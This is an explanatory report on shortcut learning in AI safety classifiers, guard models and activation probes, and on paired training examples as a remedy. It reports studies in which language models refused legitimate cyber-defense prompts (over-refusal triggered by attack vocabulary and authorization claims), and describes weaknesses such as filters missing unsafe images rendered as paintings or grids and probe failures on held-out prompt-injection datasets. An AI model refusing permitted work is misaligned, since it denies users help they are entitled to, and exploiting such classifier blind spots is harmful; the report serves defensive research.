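# Paired and contrastive training examples as a remedy for shortcut learning in safety datasets

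## What a shortcut is and what a paired example is

A researcher makes a paired training example by taking one example, changing one thing about it, and putting both versions into the training data. Machine-learning researchers use these pairs to counter shortcut learning, in which a classifier learns to rely on something that merely accompanies the right answer. Shortcut learning matters in AI safety, where classifiers screen requests to language models, filter images and check for signs that a model is lying.

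### Classifiers and their tests

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. In supervised classification, people first assemble a training set of inputs, each paired with its correct category, or label. Here *x* is an input and *y* is its label, with *y* = 1 for unsafe and *y* = 0 for safe. The classifier computes a score from *x*, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an optimization procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until the average loss is small. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The labeled inputs are the only information about what makes an input unsafe that this procedure uses.

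To check a classifier, researchers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is called an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed") because both parts follow the same distribution. It catches a classifier that has only memorized its training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data. The most useful version for safety work is the held-out-source test, which uses a dataset left out of training entirely, such as prompts that another team gathered from another website.

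A classifier can pass an i.i.d. test and still fail when the test data differ from the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. All three give the right answers on an i.i.d. test, so such a test cannot show which one the network learned. It had learned to use location. A convolutional network could not have learned that rule, because it applies the same filters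 all over an image. The rule a classifier learns therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

Low error, then, shows that a classifier has found a rule that fits, but other rules may fit equally well. This problem is called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical prediction and genomics, where the same training procedure could return predictors with equally strong held-out scores but very different behaviour in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective estimates error on data from the training distribution, so it leaves performance on other data undetermined.

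### Confounds and shortcuts

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, as location did for the stars and moons. A shortcut is a classifier's decision rule that relies on a confound and fails where the confound no longer correlates with the label. A confound is a property of the dataset, so a given classifier may ignore it.

Researchers in this field use the word "confounder" inconsistently. In causal inference, it means a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Many machine-learning papers use it for the misleading feature itself, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to organize the terms, advises against. A medical case reported by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates both senses. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray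 scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. The hospital is the confounder in the causal sense, while the token is a confound in the looser sense, which this report uses from here on.

An ordinary test can fail to reveal a shortcut. Suppose a team builds a filter for pictures of weapons from 500 unsafe and 500 safe images. The unsafe images come mostly from news sites, so 475 are photographs and 25 are drawings. The safe ones come mostly from picture books, so 475 are drawings and 25 are photographs. The rule "photographs are unsafe" is correct for 950 of the 1,000 images, and it would also score about 95% on a random test split. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut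 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such data by giving each example two labels, one for its class and one for the presence of the confound, which yields four groups here. The shortcut classifies every image correctly in the two large groups but none in the two small ones, so it would score 50%, the same as random guessing, on a new collection with equal numbers in all four groups.

The 50 exceptions often do not steer the classifier towards weapons. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts* adds that a very large network may memorize the exceptions, and that a shortcut can be the better predictor on the training data when the relevant feature is noisy (weapons half out of frame, perhaps) and the confound is clean. More data from the same news sites and picture books would only reproduce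 the same proportions. Without any exceptions, the shortcut and the intended rule would agree on every training image, so the data could not favour either.

Confounds of this kind come from how people gather data. Others exist in the world itself. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so background and species are correlated even in a perfectly fair sample of bird photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls the first kind sampling-induced correlations and the second world-induced correlations. More careful sampling removes the first kind but not the second.

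People have to decide which features count as confounds, because that depends on what the label is supposed to mean. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) observes that standard statistical learning has no concept that separates spurious associations from genuine ones, so a model learns whatever features predict the label. If the filter's policy forbids only real photographs of weapons, then photographic style is part of the task and no longer a confound.

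### Safety datasets, guard models and probes

In this report, a safety dataset is a collection of examples labelled by whether a prompt asks for something harmful, a text is hateful, an image is safe, an image came from a camera or a generator, or a language model's output is honest or deceptive. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for language-model safety alone, and found a trend towards fully synthetic data and a clear lack of naturalistic examples. Image datasets have tended to be narrow, each covering a single subject such as violence, pornography or hateful memes.

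Even within a single conversation, the label can apply to either the prompt or the model's response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) labels each prompt for malicious intent, then labels each combination of prompt and model for whether the response complied with that intent. The same prompt can therefore be unsafe with one model and safe with another.

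Guard models are classifiers that label prompts, responses or images as safe or unsafe, and they are separate from the model they protect. An operator can use a guard model to block a prompt before the protected model answers it, or to check the answer before the user sees it. Many guard models are language models fine-tuned for this task. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical recent family. Its main version takes a written safety policy and a conversation, and returns a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe and a category such as violence or self-harm. The training set has more than 1.19 million samples.

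The same report has an example of how a confound might enter a dataset. Language models with safety training rarely write unsafe responses, so the team generated them with base models, which have not had that training. A classifier trained on this data could get some of its answers right by recognizing which kind of model wrote the text. Qwen3Guard may or may not do this, but the way the team had to collect the data makes it possible.

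Qwen3Guard's scores also show why results on held-out sources can be hard to interpret. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a public set of user prompts, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public set, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode. The classifier is the same throughout, and the order changes largely because the datasets' makers drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. A drop in accuracy on a new source may therefore mean that a classifier learned a shortcut, or only that the new source's annotators followed a different policy.

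A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a larger model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) traces the idea to Alain and Bengio. In the simplest form that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the activation at position *j* of the text is a vector **x***ⱼ*, and the probe multiplies each one by a single learned vector **w** and averages over the *n* positions:

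score = (1/*n*) · Σ*ⱼ* **w**ᵀ**x***ⱼ*

The system adds a constant to the score, converts the result to a probability, and intervenes if the probability passes a threshold. The probe adds very little computation because the protected model computes its activations anyway, whereas a second language model of comparable ability could double the total. Google DeepMind has deployed such probes on Gemini, its main language model. Probes, too, are weak on data unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones. Probes are also as vulnerable to confounds as any other classifier, because training can produce any direction **w** that separates the two classes, whatever that direction represents.

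The distinction between guard models and probes is becoming less clear. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba AAIG, distinguishes external guardrails, which are separate models, from native ones, which use the protected model's activations. Its system is native but more complex than a linear probe. It combines several layers and, in some versions, keeps a running memory of the text. Its accuracy on text prompts is close to Qwen3Guard's.

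### Two kinds of pair

A label-changing pair, or counterfactual pair, is two examples made as alike as possible except for what decides the label, so that their labels differ. For example, two photographs might show the same hand at the same table in the same light, holding a knife in one and a spoon in the other. Under a policy that flags weapons, the first is unsafe and the second is safe. A label-preserving pair is two examples that share a label and differ only in a confound. The knife photograph and a drawing of it form such a pair, because both are unsafe and only the medium differs.

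Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, connect each kind of change to a test. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that should flip the label and checks that the prediction flips too. An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant and checks that the prediction stays the same. A classifier that uses only style must fail the sensitivity test, because the knife picture and the spoon picture have the same style, so it gives both the same answer and always gets exactly one right. Its accuracy over single images is 50%, but its pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both members correct, is zero. When the same two pictures are used in training, style can't help the classifier tell them apart.

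Whether a pair preserves or changes the label depends on the task. If an image generator made the drawing of the knife, the pair preserves the label for a weapon filter but changes it for a detector of AI-made images.

Label-preserving pairs are more familiar than label-changing ones. Image researchers have long trained models on altered copies of pictures, typically assuming that the alteration doesn't change the label (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025). *SafetyPairs*, the paper that describes this assumption, instead uses an image-editing model to remove whatever makes a picture unsafe while keeping the rest, which produced 1,510 label-changing pairs. Kaushik and colleagues had earlier done something similar with text, paying crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and positive into negative, without unnecessary changes.

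Paired examples vary in how closely they match. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) combines one image with two prompts that differ in a single word. With a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, a question about standing *behind* the railing is safe and one about standing *beyond* it is not. The Qwen3Guard team uses a looser match, pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier will not treat "make" as a sign of danger. A pair removes only the cues that its members share, so this one works for "make" but not for "bomb", which still appears only in the unsafe prompt. A classifier that flags every mention of bombs, even in a history question, would label both prompts correctly.

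### Contrastive examples and contrastive loss

The word "contrastive" refers to two things here that readers easily run together. Contrastive examples are data, and the label-changing pairs above are the standard case. A contrastive loss is a training objective that pulls some representations together and pushes others apart, a representation being the vector that a network computes for an input. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give the version most relevant to labelled data. For an example *i* in a training batch, with representation **z***ᵢ*, the loss is

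L*ᵢ* = −(1/|P(*i*)|) · Σ*ₚ* log [ exp(**z***ᵢ*·**z***ₚ*/τ) / Σ*ₐ* exp(**z***ᵢ*·**z***ₐ*/τ) ]

The first sum runs over P(*i*), the other examples in the batch with the same label as *i*. The sum in the denominator runs over all other examples in the batch, whatever their label. The constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls as **z***ᵢ* moves closer to its own class and away from the rest.

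No term in this formula refers to an example's partner. Any two unsafe images count as a match, and a knife picture is compared with its spoon twin only if both happen to land in the same batch. The loss therefore doesn't protect against shortcuts by itself. If nearly all unsafe images are photographs, a network can bring them together by representing photographic style. Part of the confusion arises because Khosla and colleagues also put two altered copies of each image into the batch, and these copies are a modest kind of label-preserving pair. Paired data, in turn, need no special objective. Kaushik and colleagues added their rewritten reviews to the originals and trained ordinary classifiers on both.

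In testing, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a group of examples close to a given test example. In practice, these are small edits of the test example that change its label. A model passes only if it classifies every example in the set correctly.

Paired examples deliberately supply the comparison that separately collected data lack, so they seem to address the shortcut problem directly. But someone has to know which feature decides the label, and the person or program that makes the edit may introduce other patterns. Feder and colleagues warn that counterfactual examples can replace old spurious correlations with new ones. Under what conditions does pairing make a classifier rely on the right feature?

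## Confounds measured in safety datasets

Whether a pair can make a classifier rely on the right feature depends first on which wrong features it could use instead. Safety datasets contain many of these because of how people usually assemble them, and several research groups have measured the effect.

### How separate collection produces confounds

A team training a classifier for malicious prompts needs both malicious and harmless examples. Malicious prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, so the team takes them from places where people wrote them on purpose, such as a researcher's list of harmful requests or the logs of a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Harmless prompts are plentiful, and the team takes them from a different source, perhaps an archive of office email. It then trains on the combined collections.

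Everything from one place shares that place's traits. The game's prompts all come with the same instructions to the chatbot, and the emails have subject lines and signatures. Collections can also differ in language and script or, for images, in file format. None of these traits makes an example unsafe. In the merged data each of them still predicts the label, because it predicts the place and the place predicts the label. Let *t* be a trait and *s* a source. If *t* carries no information about the label once the source is known, then

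P(*y* = 1 | *t*) = Σ*ₛ* P(*y* = 1 | *s*) · P(*s* | *t*)

If only the game's prompts have the trait, the sum has a single term, and the share of unsafe examples among prompts with the trait equals the share in the game's logs. A prompt with the trait would be equally likely to be safe or unsafe if half of the game's prompts were harmless, but is certain to be unsafe if all of them are attacks. A dataset with only one class is therefore the extreme case, because any feature that identifies the dataset, even a punctuation habit, also identifies the label.

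### Holding out a whole source

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for classifiers of malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. About 47% of the prompts are malicious. These include direct requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections (instructions planted in an email or other material that a model processes for its user).

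Two of the datasets use the same password game, so Fomin merged them for most tests. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign and six are mixed. The 11 single-class datasets contain about 61% of all prompts. Among these, all 10,114 password-game prompts come with an identical system prompt that names the same secret password, and 9,998 attacks from a Microsoft challenge are all formatted as emails with a subject and a body. A classifier could label all of these prompts correctly from the system prompt or email format, without using anything the attacker wrote.

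The main classifier is a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Fomin measured its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. It fell to 0.912 when the probe was tested on each dataset after training only on the others. Across four language models from three families, cross-validation overstated the AUC on unseen datasets by 0.080 to 0.165.

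These figures need one qualification. AUC requires both classes, so it cannot be computed on a single-class dataset, and Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out tests. The scores came from 17 separately trained classifiers, and any difference in how those classifiers scale their scores can lower the pooled AUC. Accuracies on individual datasets avoid the pooling, although they depend on a fixed threshold that suits some datasets better than others. Six datasets had official test sets, which allow a comparison between new prompts from a familiar source and prompts from an unfamiliar one:

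| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, source used in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password game) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office email) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples of the dataset, so small differences mean little. The drops of 17 points or more are too large to dismiss as sampling variation.

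Mixed datasets also have this problem. On five of the six, the weighted average gap between cross-validation and the held-out-source test was 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because 95.3% of its prompts are malicious, which makes it nearly single-class. With BIPIA included, the weighted average gap was 41.1 points.

A shortcut would produce this kind of gap, but the held-out dataset could also contain harder examples or a kind of attack that the other datasets lack. The probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, which also includes requests that depend on an accompanying context. When Fomin held out both datasets together, the training data had no dataset devoted to harmful requests. Accuracy on the two combined fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, and much of that drop probably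 reflects the missing subject matter.

Label policy can have the same effect, as Qwen3Guard's scores showed. ProtectAI's detector, trained specifically to detect prompt injection, flagged none of the harmful requests in the same benchmark, but a plain request for bomb-making instructions isn't an injection. To show that a classifier has learned a shortcut, a researcher needs evidence about which features it uses.

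### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for that evidence in two ways, first by training a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to a recognizable concept. Accuracy was 89.1% on the unprocessed activations. A prompt's source is therefore easy to identify from the same activations that a safety probe reads, though this alone doesn't show that the probe uses that information.

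The second way was to check how the safety classifier changes when a dataset disappears from its training data. A linear classifier gives each feature *j* a coefficient *wⱼ*, which sets how strongly the feature counts towards "malicious". Let *wⱼ*⁽⁻*ⁱ*⁾ be the coefficient after training without dataset *i*. The feature's retention is

*rⱼ* = min*ᵢ* ( *wⱼ*⁽⁻*ⁱ*⁾ / *wⱼ* )

Suppose a feature that is active on text about passwords has a coefficient of 2.0 after training on all the datasets. The coefficient is 1.9 without the email archive, 0.2 without the password game, and at least 1.8 after any other removal. The smallest ratio is 0.2/2.0, so the retention is 0.1, and nearly all the feature's weight came from the password game. A second feature, active on instructions to ignore safety rules, might start at 1.5 and fall to 1.2 at the lowest. Its retention is 0.8, so several datasets support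 it.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 would have passed a simpler check, because they were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious prompts as on benign ones. Removing a single dataset reduced the coefficient of one such feature to 3% of its original size.

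A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut in this report's sense. A request to reveal a secret password is real evidence of an attack, but the feature that detects such requests will have low retention if only one dataset contains them. Removing all 14 features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 of a point. Fomin suggests that other features compensated, and therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

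### Remedies that left the gap open

If source traits are the trouble, an obvious response is to adjust the training procedure so that the classifier ignores them. Fomin tried seven methods of this type, the last of them on Gemma and the rest on Llama:

| Method | How it works | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Learns features from which a second classifier cannot tell the dataset | +0.4 |
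| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by inverse dataset size | Makes prompts from small datasets count for more | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | A milder form of the same | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack category | Balances kinds of attack instead of datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
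| Zeroing shortcut features | Sets the 22 low-retention features to zero | +0.7 |

The tuning was not exhaustive, so some methods may perform better with more tuning. Adversarial training in particular gained 13 points on one dataset and lost 9 on another.

The failure of subspace projection is the most informative. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect (−0.02 points on average), so the 16 directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks. Removing those directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on the email challenge but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, whose attacks arrive in the output of software tools. This makes sense if a dataset's identity and its type of attack partly overlap. Tool output in a prompt helps to identify the source dataset, and it may also help to identify an attack that works through tool output.

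None of the seven methods adds new examples to the dataset. The password-game data contain no benign prompts in the game's format, and reweighting the existing prompts won't add any.

### Attack vocabulary

A confound can also be a single word, such as "exploit" or "payload", which people use both when attacking computers and when defending them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The three models in the study, all from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B), together refused 12.2% of the prompts.

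The researchers listed 11 attack-related terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The paper describes the two groups of prompts as semantically equivalent, but the researchers did not create them by rewording the same requests, so the result is a correlation between different prompts. Students who write "payload" are probably asking for different things from students who don't, and refusal rates also varied by task, from 43.8% for hardening a system against intrusion to 0% for analysing logs.

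The way refusals were measured adds further doubt. A program searched the responses for phrases typical of refusals, and in a sample of 200 it counted 50% as refusals, while human annotators counted 35%. One of the phrases was "could be used for", which a helpful explanation of an exploit might also contain. The program may therefore make more errors on prompts that contain attack terms.

The 11 words also cannot explain most of the refusals. The reported rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained any of them, and that these prompts account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. When Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from attack terms and claims of authorization alone, the AUC was 0.572, close to guessing. It rose to 0.827 when they used embeddings, which are vectors that represent a prompt's overall content. The models apparently reacted to a general resemblance to harmful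 requests. Scale AI's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), attributes the refusals to surface-level word cues, which goes further than this evidence supports.

The study has better evidence about claims of authorization. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders, and 11.6% of other prompts. When a language model rewrote the prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical request and its vocabulary, refusals fell to 13.7%. Each prompt and its rewrite form a label-preserving pair, so if the rewriting changed little else, differences in task can't explain the drop. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers often pretend to be authorized and that models have learned to associate the claim with attacks. If so, the claim is a confound, and collecting attacks separately from legitimate requests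 would help to create it.

### Identity words

The best-known case of a word as a confound comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 10% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, nearly 60% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

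All the comments came from one website, so this confound did not arise from merging two sources. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists several possible origins for such a bias, including the make-up of the site's users, labelers' prejudices, and how researchers choose comments to label. Part of the correlation may also reflect real usage, because people do use the names of some groups as insults.

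To test their explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 non-toxic passages containing the affected identity words, taken from Wikipedia articles. They chose how many to add for each word and text length so that the share of toxic examples matched the rest of the dataset. They balanced by length because toxic comments tended to be shorter, which made length a confound too. For a control model, they added 4,620 random article passages instead. They tested the models on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting many different identity words into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything".

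The average AUC on the template sentences was 0.952 for the original model, 0.946 for the control and 0.960 for the balanced model. On ordinary comments, the balanced model did about as well as the original (0.959 against 0.960). The gain is small, but the design is strong because the control rules out the quantity of data as the cause and the templates change only the identity word. One weakness is that the added passages came from encyclopedia articles. A model could learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose but still treat it as suspicious in comments, and the templates would only partly reveal this because they resemble neither.

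*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial automated text moderation services and found that they still relied heavily on the names of groups. The services blocked counter-speech and plain descriptions that contained words such as "Jews" or "Muslims", and they missed hateful messages that used coded language in place of a group's name. A shortcut based on identity words would produce both errors, whereas greater strictness alone would explain only the wrongful blocking. The auditors had no access to the services' models, so the audit can't connect these errors to particular training data.

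### People and style in images

Filters for sexual images have a similar problem with pictures of women. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used filters on images that were all supposed to be safe, so every flag counted as a false alarm. One filter, built on CLIP (a general model that relates images to text), flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people, but 7.5% of those in GCC, a collection of captioned web images that included people. All three filters flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men, by as much as 17.9 percentage points.

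Part of that difference may come from the images themselves. It was larger on GCC than on MSCOCO, a second photo collection, and Leu and colleagues note that GCC's looser collection method may have let in more borderline images. Yet most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating or playing sport, and an analysis of which pixels most affected the filters' decisions highlighted women's faces. Faces have no bearing on whether an image is sexual, so this is more direct evidence of a shortcut than the difference in rates. The audit did not measure how many unsafe images the filters missed.

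The origin of the association is less clear. If women appear more often in a filter's pornographic training images than in its safe ones, training would produce the association in the way described above. But one of the three filters was not trained on labelled safe and unsafe images. It compares CLIP's representation of a picture with 17 fixed concepts, and it also flagged women more often. Its association must come from CLIP's general training or from the choice of concepts and thresholds, so better safety data can't remove it.

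Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied image style in *UnsafeBench*, labelling about 10,000 images under one policy. Some images came from the web and others from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. On sexual images, two filters trained on real pictures did worse on generated ones. The F1 score fell from 0.783 to 0.678 for NSFW_Detector and from 0.650 to 0.596 for NudeNet. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures, did better on those, scoring 0.815 compared with 0.692 on real images.

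This crossing is consistent with the filters depending on the source of their training images. If generated images were harder to judge, or if the annotators had labelled them badly, all three filters should have done worse on them. But Q16, another filter trained on real images, only partly follows the pattern. It did worse on generated violence but much better on generated images in the "shocking" category, where its F1 score rose from 0.630 to 0.836. The labels are also uncertain, since agreement among the annotators was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

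Qu and colleagues noticed that the filters often missed unsafe content in an artistic style or in a grid of several small pictures, so they tested both traits. They took real unsafe photographs that the filters had classified correctly, used an image generator to turn each into an oil painting at six strengths, and also arranged each into grids of three sizes. After they discarded cases where the content had changed, 17 photographs and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids larger. These label-preserving pairs isolate style and layout far better than a comparison of two collections. However, the test is small, and accuracy could only stay the same or fall because the filters had classified all the original photographs correctly.

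The result also depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues judge an image by its content regardless of its style, but they acknowledge that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in a work of art.

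## What pairing changes in the data

Unlike reweighting, pairing adds new prompts to the collection, and its effect on a confound is easiest to see in a small invented dataset.

### A worked example

A team has 1,000 unsafe prompts and 1,000 safe ones. The word "poison" appears in 900 of the unsafe prompts and 100 of the safe ones, so a prompt with the word is unsafe 90% of the time and a prompt without it 10% of the time. The word doesn't make a prompt unsafe, because people also ask about poison to keep pets away from it.

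An editor writes a safe partner for each unsafe prompt, changing as little as possible. "Which poison could I put in the dog's food?" becomes "Which poison could be in the dog's food?" The edits keep the word "poison" wherever it appears, so the partners add 900 safe prompts that contain it and 100 that don't. The editor then writes an unsafe partner for each original safe prompt, turning "How do I stop the dog barking?" into "How do I stop the dog breathing?" These partners add 100 unsafe prompts that contain the word and 900 that don't.

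| Training data | With the word (unsafe / safe) | Without the word (unsafe / safe) | Unsafe share with the word | Unsafe share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 | 90% | 10% |
| Plus safe partners | 900 / 1,000 | 100 / 1,000 | 47% | 9% |
| Plus unsafe partners as well | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

If the team adds only safe partners, a prompt with the word is still about five times as likely to be unsafe as one without it. The unsafe share among prompts with the word is 47%, compared with a third for the enlarged dataset as a whole. The difference remains because the original safe prompts have no partners, and nine in ten of them lack the word. If the team counts each unsafe prompt twice to balance the classes, the unsafe share becomes 64% among prompts with the word and 17% among those without it.

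Cross-entropy measures how much training can gain from the word. In the original data, a classifier that uses only the word has an average loss 0.37 lower than one that uses no features. Adding safe partners reduces that difference to 0.09, and adding partners for both classes reduces it to zero.

The last result holds for much more than this word. When every example has a partner with the opposite label, any feature that both partners share occurs equally often with each label. This applies to a prompt's length, punctuation, subject, any combination of these, and features nobody has noticed. The editor therefore has to know what decides the label but doesn't need a list of the confounds. Reweighting and the other methods Fomin tried require knowing at least which dataset or group each example belongs to.

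### Pairing only one class

An editor wrote one of the two examples in each pair, so they differ in authorship as well as in the deciding feature. If the editor is a language model that writes slightly more formally than the original users, that formality is an edit trace.

If only the unsafe prompts have partners, all 1,000 edited prompts are safe, and the trace predicts "safe" perfectly. A classifier can then label every partner correctly without considering who wants to poison whom. On the 2,000 original prompts, the word still predicts the label as well as it did before. The rule "safe if formal, otherwise go by the word" is correct for 2,800 of the 3,000 prompts. A classifier that learned this rule would treat ordinary prompts as if the team had never added the partners and would also label a formally worded request for poison as safe.

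The team could discard the 1,000 safe prompts that have no partners. The word would then appear in 900 unsafe and 900 safe prompts, so it would no longer help predict the label. But every remaining safe prompt would be edited and every unsafe prompt would be original, so a model could label the entire dataset correctly using only the trace left by editing.

Pairing both classes puts the trace on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe prompts, so the trace alone does not predict the label. It can still help when combined with the word "poison". Among the edited prompts, the word's correlation with the unsafe label is reversed, since only 100 of the 1,000 that contain it are unsafe. A classifier that relied on the word and switched its answer whenever a prompt looked edited would be right 90% of the time. A linear classifier given only these two features could not represent that rule, but a neural network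 could. Pairing both classes therefore makes the trace much harder, but not impossible, to exploit.

### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out when editing removes the correlation between a single feature and the label. They begin with an ideal task in which no feature is informative by itself, so that exactly half the examples with any given word have each label. They then model biased collection as selective discarding. Whenever a word appears in an example with *y* = 0, the collector throws the example away with probability *r* and draws another. Among the examples that remain and contain the word,

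P(*y* = 1 | word) = 1/(2 − *r*)

A share of 90% corresponds to *r* = 8/9, as if the collector had thrown away eight of every nine safe prompts about poison. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles what many kinds of human bias produce, not that people discard examples this way.

More data from the same process only makes the bias easier to detect. If 53% of a word's occurrences are in unsafe prompts, the deviation from one half is 1.9 standard errors after 1,000 occurrences, which could be chance, and 6 after 10,000. Small deviations also affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Depending on the label, the model's average probability for that label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated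 with it than for the 50 least associated. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this is a rough measure of what the model does with whole sentences.

For edits, two probabilities matter, both among edited examples that contain the word. One is *s*, the probability that the edit changed the label, and the other is *e*, the probability that the edit introduced the word. If the excess is the amount by which the unsafe share exceeds one half, the result in *Competency Problems* can be rearranged as

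excess after editing = (1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*) × excess before editing

The edited examples are therefore unbiased only if the originals were unbiased, if *e* = 1, or if *s* = ½. With *e* = 1, an edited text would contain none of the original's words. That leaves *s* = ½, and the paper recommends edits that change the label about half the time.

This seems to contradict the worked example, in which every edit changes the label and keeps the word (*s* = 1 and *e* = 0). There the formula turns an excess of +0.4 into −0.4, which matches the counts, since 10% of the edited prompts with the word are unsafe. But the formula describes only the edited examples. Training on the originals and edits together combines +0.4 and −0.4, which gives zero. If only half the edits had changed the label, the edited prompts would be balanced on their own, but 70% of all prompts with the word would be unsafe. So the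 best rate of label changes depends on whether the originals stay in the training set.

Gardner and colleagues compared the formula with edits from the contrast-set project. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median *s* across words was 0.43. Many words correlated detectably with "yes" in the original questions, but almost none did in the edited ones. In the film reviews, *s* was 1 for every word, and the edited reviews had about as many correlated words as the originals. Both results fit the formula, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

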